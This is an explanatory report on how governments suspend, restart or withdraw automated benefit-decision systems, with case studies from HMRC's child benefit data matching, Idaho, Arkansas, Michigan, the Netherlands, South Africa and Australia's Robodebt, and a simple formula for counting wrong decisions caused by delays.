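# Suspending Automated Decision Systems in Government: Procedures, Record and Results

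## What it takes to suspend an automated decision system

An automated decision system is any software that decides whether a person receives or loses a government benefit, or that supplies the basis for that decision. It may apply fixed rules or a model learned from past cases. An agency suspends a system when it halts the software, or the decisions that follow from it, and intends the halt to be temporary. It withdraws a system when it stops using it permanently. Most known suspensions and withdrawals concern adverse decisions, which refuse, cut, suspend or cancel a benefit, or allege a debt or fraud.

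### A child benefit case

In autumn 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to tell a Belfast mother that it had stopped her child benefit. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* calls her Maria. She had flown from Belfast to Italy for a short break and come home through Dublin. Nobody checks UK passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office, the interior ministry, had a record of her leaving but not of her return.

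According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office matched airline passenger data against child benefit records and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then opened an enquiry, withheld the payment at once and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, since staff decided to withhold each payment. Staff did make that decision, but the data match supplied the reason for it, and HMRC had just removed the main check between the match and the decision. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the person still worked in the UK, and dropped 12% of the matches on that ground. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged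 the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

Other agencies give software a larger part. A rule engine, which is a program that applies legal conditions to the facts on file, can work out a payment or end it. A risk score can pick the cases that investigators open. In the Australian scheme that penalises job seekers for missed appointments and similar failures, an official who found no reasonable excuse recorded the failure on the computer, and the computer then cancelled the payment and sought no further decision from anyone, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). (The Ombudsman investigates complaints against Australian federal agencies.)

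### What "off" means

Fixed-rule systems are the easiest to stop in part, because each rule corresponds to some provision of law or policy and technicians can disable one while leaving the rest running. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for agencies, describes alerts that warn staff when a rule may be out of date, so that they can turn off that part of the system. It also advises agencies to keep old versions of the rules in working order so that they can go back to them. Often the useful partial stop is to halt one consequence of a finding while everything else keeps running. If the Australian computer had only stored the recorded failure, nobody would have lost a payment automatically.

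A learned risk model combines many facts about a person into a score, so it has no single rule to disable. The agency can either stop using the score or retrain the model. Switching the model off prevents new scores, but old ones stay in case files and work queues, where investigators may still act on them. The agency therefore also has to tell staff what to do with scores already issued. Stopping a data-matching scheme also leaves its earlier effects in place. When HMRC halted its scheme, it stopped exchanging data with the Home Office and stopped opening enquiries, but it had to take separate action for the 23,794 people whose payments it had already withheld.

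Generative assistants, general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot that write or summarise text on request, are the hardest systems to switch off. An agency can cancel its licences and block the websites, but it can't as easily stop employees using a tool on their own phones or identify which paragraphs in old case notes an assistant drafted.

### The six steps of a stop

A complete stop has six steps. Someone detects the fault, someone with authority decides to act, and staff carry out the order. The agency then needs a fallback, or a way to handle cases in the meantime, and a remedy for the people it has already wronged. Finally, it restarts or withdraws the system.

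Claimants and the staff who answer them tend to notice problems first. At HMRC, weekly calls had never exceeded 10% of open enquiries, but they reached 13% in the week of 29 September 2025 and later rose to 19%. HMRC saw a need to act around the middle of October. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise, probably because there were fewer than 24,000 enquiries among 6.9 million families. The scheme's indicators covered areas such as non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but National Audit Office staff found no direct measure of claimants' experience among them.

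Internal checks can also rest on the same mistake they are meant to find. Both Australian agencies assumed that their automatic cancellations matched the law, and based their tests on that assumption. Outside lawyers raised the problem while advising on another question. Publicity might help. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate. A claimant's adviser with such a list can at least suspect the software after seeing the same odd letter three times.

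Suspending an automated decision system requires that someone with the authority to stop it learns of the problem. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development cut off winter energy payments to pensioners who had not returned a review form, because a new law lacked the clause that should have protected those payments. A staff member queried this on 30 April 2026, two days after the season's payments began, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent until 13 August. Between those dates, frontline staff and clients kept asking about the problem and were told, correctly, that the system was working as the law required. The dates come from News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), which summarises the ministry's own review and which its publisher labels as written by AI. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports the same delay of months.

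Agencies also lose time by waiting for certainty. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to pause cancellations after the lawyers' warning, and spent much of that time obtaining legal advice. Some caution can be justified, because an agency that halts a lawful system on a weak suspicion stops applying the law that parliament passed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but faulted it for continuing after draft advice had made the risk clear. Some laws and policies require agencies to stop, rather than leaving the decision to them.

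Technicians, operations managers and sometimes contractors carry out the order. It has to cover every route by which the software can produce the decision. In July 2024 the Australian department paused cancellations under one section of the social security law, but the computer kept cancelling payments under another section, and 45 more people lost their payments before a second pause in late September. Such cases are leakage, meaning adverse decisions issued after the order that the stop should have prevented.

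While a system is suspended, an agency can have staff decide cases by hand, keep paying everyone, or let cases wait. Under the Ombudsman's guide, a trained officer should be able to make the decision manually and explain it to the applicant, but an agency may not have one. HMRC's temporary staff were too inexperienced to do the payroll check in August, and in October HMRC had to train them to do a simplified version while it dealt with the problems that the missing check had caused.

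Remedy means finding the people affected, restoring what they lost and compensating them. This is faster when the system keeps an audit trail, a record of each step towards each decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to have remedy plans ready before launch. The options range from suspending the effect of decisions, to remaking them one at a time, to waiving them in bulk. HMRC used a bulk method for part of its caseload and had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries into people who turned out to be eligible, leaving about a thousand families waiting into the new year.

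By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. But it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, so the total partly depends on who had the energy to claim. New Zealand's ministry paid the benefits it owed but no compensation, because its governing law does not authorise compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit.

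The most common failure in correcting a system's past decisions may be that nobody tries. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, found that most owners who gave up a system already in use left its past decisions standing. Even a corrected decision can raise legal questions. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials who commission Australian legislation to consider whether a claimant can appeal when a person replaces the computer's decision with a new one.

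HMRC's restart in March 2026 is an example of the last step. It took on 50 new cases a week at first and about 100 from the second half of April. Claimants now had a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC withheld anything. HMRC moved the payroll check back to the start of the process and removed Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, while the Home Office added ferry and rail crossings to its data. An agency can fail at this step by restarting before it has fixed the fault, or by neither fixing nor withdrawing the suspended system, leaving staff to improvise around it.

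### What a stop costs

How much disruption a suspension causes depends on what the system does. An agency can switch off software that only picks people to penalise without interrupting anyone's payments. If the same software also calculates payments, switching all of it off delays money that people are owed.

The clearest drawback of suspending a system is that fraud checks stop. HMRC did use travel data to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming, and 38% of the suspended claims in the first rollout turned out to be fraudulent or incorrect. HMRC opened no new enquiries from the end of October to March, so it kept paying people who had moved abroad but whose claims it had not yet checked. It put gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. The halt can't account for the whole gap, because the rollout was already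 going badly. Most of the lost savings seem to be only delayed, since HMRC expects its savings over five years to stay broadly the same.

An agency that suspends an automated system also needs enough staff to do the work by hand. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development misjudged how much staff time a new round of checks would take, although it had not stopped a system. It expected a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances. About 80% did, and each change took longer to process. According to the ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the backlog led to wrongful suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 on supplementary assistance, though some were resolved before the next payment was due. Staff went through 51,000 files individually to find these cases. An agency that underestimates the work as badly when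 it switches to manual handling could replace one set of wrong decisions with another.

### Counting the harm

The harm from a faulty system depends on how fast it produces wrong decisions and how long it runs. Detection delay is the time from the first wrong decision to the agency's first knowledge of the fault. Decision delay is the time from that knowledge to the order to stop. Then:

**wrong decisions = wrong decisions per week × (detection delay + decision delay + weeks to carry out the order) + leakage**

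All delays are in weeks. The first part of the sum includes wrong decisions made while staff are still carrying out the order, and leakage covers those made later, so no case counts twice.

In an invented example, a system makes 40 wrong decisions a week, each about a different person. The agency needs 70 weeks to notice, 40 weeks to decide and 2 weeks to carry out the order. Over those 112 weeks, the system harms 40 × 112 = 4,480 people, not counting any leakage. If the agency had decided in 2 weeks instead of 40, the total would fall to 74 weeks and 2,960 people. The quicker decision would spare 1,520 people without any improvement to the software or the monitoring. Delays on this scale do occur. The Australian fault ran for about 17 months before anyone noticed it, and then for almost ten more months.

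It can be hard to tell where detection delay ends and decision delay begins. In New Zealand, if the ministry first knew of the problem when the query was raised on 30 April, detection took two days and the following 15 weeks were decision delay. If it knew only once its senior leaders did, nearly all of the delay was detection. The total is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because better monitoring would have done little for a ministry whose staff had already spotted the problem.

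The formula also assumes a steady weekly rate. If the rate changes, each week has to be counted separately. HMRC took only about two weeks to go from seeing the problem to halting new enquiries, but it had been expanding the scheme, from a few hundred new enquiries a week in August to 4,599 in the week of 13 October and 5,240 in the week after. Those two weeks produced 9,839 enquiries, about two fifths of the whole rollout. If 59% of them concerned eligible people, as in the rollout overall, about 5,800 families lost their payments while HMRC decided what to do. The true number may be somewhat lower, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, and a few ineligible people were probably counted as eligible.

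But on the same assumption, if the halt had come earlier, HMRC would have kept paying about 3,700 ineligible claims. At £27.05 a week, the 2026-27 rate for a first child, that would have cost roughly £100,000 for each week of the halt, and more where families had several children. The restart was capped at 50 cases a week, so a match as faulty as the first would have drawn in about 30 eligible families a week, and HMRC would have asked them for evidence before it withheld any money.

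## Systems stopped by court order, 2012 to 2026

HMRC halted its own scheme about two weeks after it saw a problem. Other agencies have kept using disputed systems until the people harmed went to court. A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, or declare the rule behind the software invalid. Judges did one or the other in Idaho, Arkansas, the Netherlands and South Africa. In Michigan, people accused of fraud through the software won money in lawsuits.

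### Idaho's disability budgets

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live outside institutions with help paid for by Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare gives each of them a budget, which limits the care they can buy. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how software set that budget. An assessor visited, ticked boxes on a six-page form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum, the "constant", and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

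In July 2011 the department sent letters that cut people's budgets without explaining why. It claimed that the reasons were trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The people affected sued in 2012, represented by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation.

The court ruled on the letters long before it ruled on the formula. An early injunction restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their levels before 1 July 2011 and barred new cuts until the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, approved the department's letter. Winmill rejected the first draft because people could not tell from it why their budgets had fallen. In 2014 Winmill rejected a second draft and extended the injunction to everyone in the programme. The ACLU of Idaho expected the extension to restore over $16 million (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, 2014). The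 injunction was a partial stop, because the department could still run the formula and refuse services to people who no longer qualified for them, but could not act on a lower budget.

The department's own staff described the formula's flaws under oath. They had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or had absurd values, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original set. (Winmill put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the first exclusions.) The department replied that the sample was still statistically significant, but it also underrepresented the area around Caldwell,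 where a change in record keeping had left gaps.

Department staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or about 360 to 540 people. Before the department abolished the practice, staff reconsidered disputed budgets and raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with badly wrong budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for reconsideration, so the 62% is not an estimate of how often the formula was wrong, but it suggests that reconsideration was worthwhile.

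The department also knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had never done so. Its programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test the results but had received legal advice to halt testing and improvements during the litigation. By this account, the lawsuit protected people from the cuts but also gave the department a reason not to fix the formula.

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated their constitutional right to due process. He did not order the department to withdraw it. Both sides said they wanted an accurate formula, but their experts disagreed about how to repair it, and the judge gave the department 90 days to file a plan for improving and testing it, drawn up with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The department also had to plan for people who could not manage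 an appeal by themselves. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the programme manager had told a lawyer "I'm not aware that we do anything" to make sure that appeals got filed for people who had no family, guardian or willing volunteer.

The parties settled in October 2016, more than five years after the letters. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the department agreed to write down what a person must show to get a higher budget, let people copy their full assessment, and explain changes in its letters. The injunctions restored budgets, which pays for care from then on but doesn't make up for any therapy a person missed in the meantime.

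### Arkansas's home-care hours

In 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Recipients who sued alleged that the change cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the first appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

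The people who lost hours noticed at once, without monitoring software, but neither they nor the department could say how the computer had arrived at the new number. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told Axios for *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half it employed nobody who could explain how the algorithm worked. De Liban eventually worked it out alone. This is one side's account, though it fits with how long the dispute lasted.

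At first, a temporary order protected only the named plaintiffs. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it in November 2017. On 14 May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm at all until it had properly adopted a rule authorising it. Arkansas Online's *Judge* (2018) reports that Griffen found the department had failed to give adequate public notice before the switch. This ground was narrow, since the same algorithm would have passed that test if the department had given adequate notice.

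The department responded within days by proposing an emergency rule, which Arkansas law allows without public notice in response to imminent peril or to comply with federal law. The rule took effect on Friday 18 May. Griffen suspended it the following Monday and held the department in contempt of court two days later, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. He called the emergency rule "deliberate and calculated disobedience".

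Arkansas Online reported that the department had a backlog of 870 unprocessed applications and that another 1,360 people were due for an annual assessment. The department seems to have had no fallback ready, although nurses had been doing this work only a few years before. A late assessment could be harmless or even welcome for people already in the programme, if they kept their old hours. New applicants had the most to lose from waiting.

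In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. It held that the department had not violated the express terms of the order by making an emergency rule, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The disagreement was over whether Griffen had forbidden the algorithm itself, which would make the emergency rule a way around the order, or only its use without the missing procedure, which the emergency rule supplied. The answer had little practical effect by then, because the department had adopted a new rule while its appeal was pending and the trial court had dissolved the injunction, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The general ban had lasted less than a year and could not make up for the hours of care that people had already missed.

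### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013, and until 2015 the system made findings of fraud automatically. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a person's data, however small, as possible fraud and gave the person ten days to respond. The system also created discrepancies by averaging people's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques.

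Averaging a person's pay over a quarter can make it look as if they hid earnings while claiming benefits. In an invented example, a woman earns $900 a week for ten weeks, loses her job, and correctly reports no earnings for the next three weeks while she claims benefits. Her $9,000 pay for the quarter averages about $692 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each week of her claim. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts with much the same arithmetic.

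The agency charged more than 40,000 people in the first two years and demanded roughly five times what they had received. People could get a human to review their case only by appealing and appearing before an administrative law judge. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, argues that even this review was meaningless because nobody could explain to the judge how the system had reached its finding.

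A later state review of 22,000 cases marked as fraud found no fraud in 93% of them, or about 20,500. That rate applies only to the reviewed cases, although people often quote it as the error rate of MiDAS. The rate among the other cases may have been higher or lower. If all the reviewed cases came from the first 40,000 or so accusations, about half of those accusations were false even if every unreviewed one was correct.

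The accused brought several lawsuits, including the class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and many of them received repayments and damages through settlements. Unlike the injunctions in Idaho and Arkansas, the Michigan litigation compensated people for past harm. Compensation works better for a wrongful debt, which is itself a sum of money, than for missed visits from a carer.

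### The Dutch risk model

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", linked personal records held by different Dutch government bodies and flagged people who seemed more likely to be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A flag gave an agency a reason to investigate but did not itself cut anyone's benefit.

On 5 February 2020, in a case brought against the state by civil society groups, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, the judges could not verify how SyRI selected people, and those selected had little chance of defending themselves. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it, but found the safeguards too weak to justify such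 a large intrusion into private life.

The government did not appeal. The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis without anyone having to prove a single false accusation, an important difference from the American cases. The Idaho plaintiffs spent years obtaining the data behind a formula before they could show it was faulty, whereas the Hague court treated SyRI's secrecy as a fault in itself. But a ruling of this kind compensates nobody and does not show how many of SyRI's flags were wrong.

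### South Africa's monthly bank checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vets them with software that looks each person up in government databases, such as the tax and unemployment insurance records, and checks how much money came into their bank account that month. Anyone who received more than R624 does not get the grant.

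In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) found that the bank check counts every deposit, whatever the money was for. So if a woman's brother sent her R700 to pass on to their mother, she would lose that month's grant. The databases also kept listing people after they had left the job or course that put them there. A 2021 report cited in the case estimated, from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, that the databases could lead SASSA to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The report did not count actual rejections, but both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow because rejected applicants could not submit new evidence.

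SASSA already knew all of this and had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. In the formula for counting harm, the detection delay had ended and the agency was well into the decision delay.

The number of people the software shut out is harder to establish. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when stricter regulations came in. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an explainer by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall in successful applicants to the new digital process. But the same regulations lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, and applications also fell by nearly half. Some people lost approval because the government had deliberately made them ineligible, and others never applied. The software therefore can't have caused the whole drop, and its share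 can't be calculated from these totals.

The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023. On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala struck down the regulations that authorised the database and bank checks, and ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments. The applicants had offered a milder alternative for the bank check, which would have suspended the use of its results by SASSA until the court was satisfied that the faults were fixed, but Twala chose outright invalidity. The government wanted two years for repairs, which Twala judged too long for people who do not know where their next meal will come from.

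The order has not taken effect. In March 2025, Twala granted the government leave to appeal the whole judgment. Under section 18 of the Superior Courts Act (2013), as published by Acts Online, an appeal suspends a court's decision unless the court orders otherwise in exceptional circumstances. The department said that SASSA would continue administering the grant, as reported in The Citizen's *Covid-19 SRD grants will still be paid this month*.

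The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported from the hearing that the monthly bank checks were continuing. Counsel for the department and SASSA told the judges that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing the automated process with human decisions would bring "administrative paralysis". The Treasury said that expanding the grant could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. That range depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it does not measure the cost of turning off the bank check.

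The paralysis argument deserves more weight, since checking 15 million people monthly means 180 million checks a year, which no office could do by hand. But the checks don't have to be monthly. GroundUp's *Can the SRD grant court order be implemented?* points out that applicants for other grants can declare their income in a sworn affidavit, that SASSA can then ask for bank statements, and that most recipients needn't reapply unless their status changes or SASSA reviews the grant. Checking each person once a year would reduce the load to 15 million checks. That is still a lot of work, and SASSA would pay some people who no longer qualified, but the agency already knows how to run this fallback.

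*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges had still not ruled on 25 November 2026. By then SASSA could have run 22 more monthly rounds since the High Court found the checks unlawful. The case has also delayed the policy meant to replace the grant, because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. The government has extended the existing grant to March 2028. Even if the applicants win, Twala's order contains no back pay for people the checks wrongly refused, but it does require a plan for the 10% to 15% of approved applicants who were not receiving their money each month.

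The disputed method may have spread in the meantime. The IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) alleges that the Treasury has used conditions on SASSA's budget to push the same kind of checks onto grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. The IEJ is a party to the case, so it has an interest in making this claim. If the claim is true, more people faced these checks in 2026 than when the court ruled against the method.

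### How good a brake is a court?

One could conclude from these cases that only courts reliably stop such systems. Idaho's department had an estimate from its own staff that hundreds of people were getting too little, and SASSA had its own reports, but neither agency stopped its system. Litigation also uncovers facts that complaints would not, because an agency can ignore a claimant's letter but its analyst has to answer questions under oath. The $24 million budget came to light through such testimony.

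Agencies can stop automated systems without a court order, as HMRC did. Court cases are a biased sample, because a dispute tends to reach judgment when the agency has refused to back down. When an agency quietly switches a system off, there is no judgment, so court records alone can't show how often this happens.

It is also doubtful that lawsuits are a reliable way to stop a system, because they are slow and expensive. Nearly three years passed in Idaho between the first cuts and the injunction that covered everyone, and about two years passed in Arkansas. The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had accumulated $400,234 in fees by 2016, excluding work on the motions that Winmill was deciding. The state had to pay only because the plaintiffs won. Jennifer Lord, who represented the accused in the Michigan class action, told States Newsroom that people who rely on public benefits have the least access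 to legal help.

The length of a case may matter less than who has to live under the disputed decision while it runs. Idaho's department also appealed and did not lose until 2015, but the injunction stayed in place, so the cuts remained on hold. In South Africa, the bank checks continue during the appeal. One reason for this default is that if the government wins, it would find it nearly impossible to recover money paid in the meantime to people who did not qualify. But the state risks R370 a month per person, while someone wrongly refused loses most of their food money.

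Critics also say that a court order binds one method and leaves the agency free to find another. Arkansas supports this criticism, and Michigan does to some extent, since a different department there has since adopted an AI tool to review food-aid cases. In Idaho, however, the right to see how the state reached a decision applied to the replacement as well as the original. The state considered a new assessment whose publisher forbids Medicaid recipients to see the manual, and asked a federal court for permission to withhold it from them. The court refused and held the policy unconstitutional, according to the ACLU of Idaho. An agency can correct a missing public notice in a few days, as Arkansas tried to, but correcting secrecy requires disclosure, which lets claimants check the next formula too.

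Early and provisional orders are therefore at least as valuable to claimants as the final judgment. The first Idaho injunction froze the plaintiffs' cuts without settling anything about the formula, years before anyone had shown that it was faulty. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a final order but not a provisional one, so a temporary order to disregard the bank results might have stayed in force during the appeal that has kept Twala's judgment from taking effect.

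## Systems withdrawn by governments, 2015 to 2023

Most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied ended because the organisation building or using them chose to stop. That choice can come long after the organisation learns of a fault. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients without adequate evidence that they owed it. The government dropped the method behind these demands in November 2019, almost five years after its own lawyers first questioned whether the method was legal.

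### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy. Employers reported to the tax office only what they had paid a person over a longer period, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between the tax record and a person's declared income as a reason to look at the file. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person first, and asked the employer for details if that didn't settle the matter.

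For Robodebt, the Department of Human Services planned 866,857 reviews covering three past tax years, and wanted software to do nearly all of the work. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, the department asked people to explain online why the income they had reported differed from their employer's total. If someone did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It treated the average as the person's real income in every fortnight, calculated the benefit they should have received, and raised a debt for the difference. The department often added a 10% penalty.

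Michigan's software averaged pay in much the same way. An invented example with a simplified benefit rule shows how the average became a debt in Australia. A woman earns $1,200 in each of 13 fortnights from July to December. She then loses her job. From January to June she correctly reports no earnings and receives $500 a fortnight. Her $15,600 for the tax year averages $600 over 26 fortnights. Suppose people may earn $150 a fortnight before they lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software then concludes that the department overpaid her by:

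**0.5 × ($600 − $150) = $225 a fortnight**

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, that makes a debt of $2,925, or $3,217.50 with the penalty. She owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned $600 every fortnight. The department had sometimes used it before, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence of a steady income. But many people on benefits have no steady income. According to an analysis on Austaxpolicy, assuming a steady income suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

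People could in principle correct the figures by sending in payslips, but the department was asking about work they had done up to five years earlier, and its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated.

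### Warnings before the launch

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In an analysis that year, staff at the Department of Human Services calculated debts both by averaging and by hand, and the two amounts differed for just over 95% of the debts, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

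In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. This would have meant retrospectively changing the basis on which people had received their benefits, and parliament would probably have resisted. Within weeks, officials had prepared a version for Cabinet in which they did not mention averaging, said no legislation was necessary, and promised that how income was assessed would not change. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The government expected the whole package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme.

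The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the submission was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. According to Canberra Daily, it attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The earlier Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, was more critical of Morrison, concluding that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question.

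The department then ran a pilot between May and June 2015, and about 60% of the people in it did not respond. The software averaged the income of anyone who did not respond, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior civil servant, but Withnell decided not to send it. A manual version of the scheme began on 1 July 2015. The online version grew from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

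Officials knew of Robodebt's fault before the first wrong decision, so its detection delay in the formula for counting harm is zero, and all 229 weeks from the start of the manual version to the halt count as decision delay. The decision delay is still almost three years if counted from January 2017, when newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Some might prefer this later date on the grounds that the 2014 advice was cautiously worded and few people had read it.

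### The partial pause of 2017

The Department of Human Services paused part of the scheme in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission dates the pause to January and says the online system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April. The Attorney-General's Department describes a pause that was narrower in scope. From February to August, Human Services stopped applying averages to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. On that account, the pause covered the people most at risk of a false debt.

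The department used the pause to work on the website and the letters, and to add a manual step before the software could calculate an averaged debt. Staff could catch typing errors at this step, but could not tell from an annual total what someone had earned in a given month. The department did not reconsider averaging itself, though doing so could have ended the scheme's main fault. The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, wanted the system to work better but was not open to changing its basis. The department went on to use averaging in between 52% and 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017-18 to 2019-20.

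On 6 January 2017, the department's acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging. The department then had no legal advice of its own on whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told officials to stop work on the request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. It also concluded that she decided not to accept a critical report the department had commissioned from the consultants PwC. The anti-corruption commission later cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct.

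The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance of an outside check that year, and its scope included the legal basis of the scheme. By then, officials at the Department of Social Services had obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice. The lawyer now said the department could use averages "as a last resort" when people did not supply their own figures, but cited no legislation or case that said so. The officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, the officials handed it over and said the scheme had since changed to let people correct their income, although that option had been part of the plan from the beginning.

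The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme had many technical problems, but that the debts it raised were accurate on the information available and its rules reflected the requirements of the law. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. The Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made to the investigators.

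For the next two years, ministers and officials answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report, so recipients were worse off than if there had been no investigation. In February 2019 the Ombudsman returned to the question of legality in a draft follow-up report. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell, replied that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section on legality. Two weeks later, on 27 March, government lawyers gave Leon draft advice that suggested otherwise. Leon did not tell the Ombudsman, who published the report without the section.

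Averaging was a "last resort", as officials called it for years, only because the department had given up the more expensive step of asking employers what people earned. It already had the legal powers to ask, and had used them routinely before Robodebt. An agency can't let people keep an overpayment just because they ignore its letters, but their silence is no evidence of how much they earned in a particular fortnight.

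### Tribunal losses that changed one debt at a time

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could cancel a debt. On 8 March 2017, a tribunal member decided that income averaging was unlawful because an average was not enough evidence for a debt. Other members reached similar decisions. The Department of Human Services disagreed with these decisions. Under its arrangements with Social Services, it should have referred such cases for a possible appeal to the tribunal's higher level, but it appealed none of them. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won and continued to average other recipients' income.

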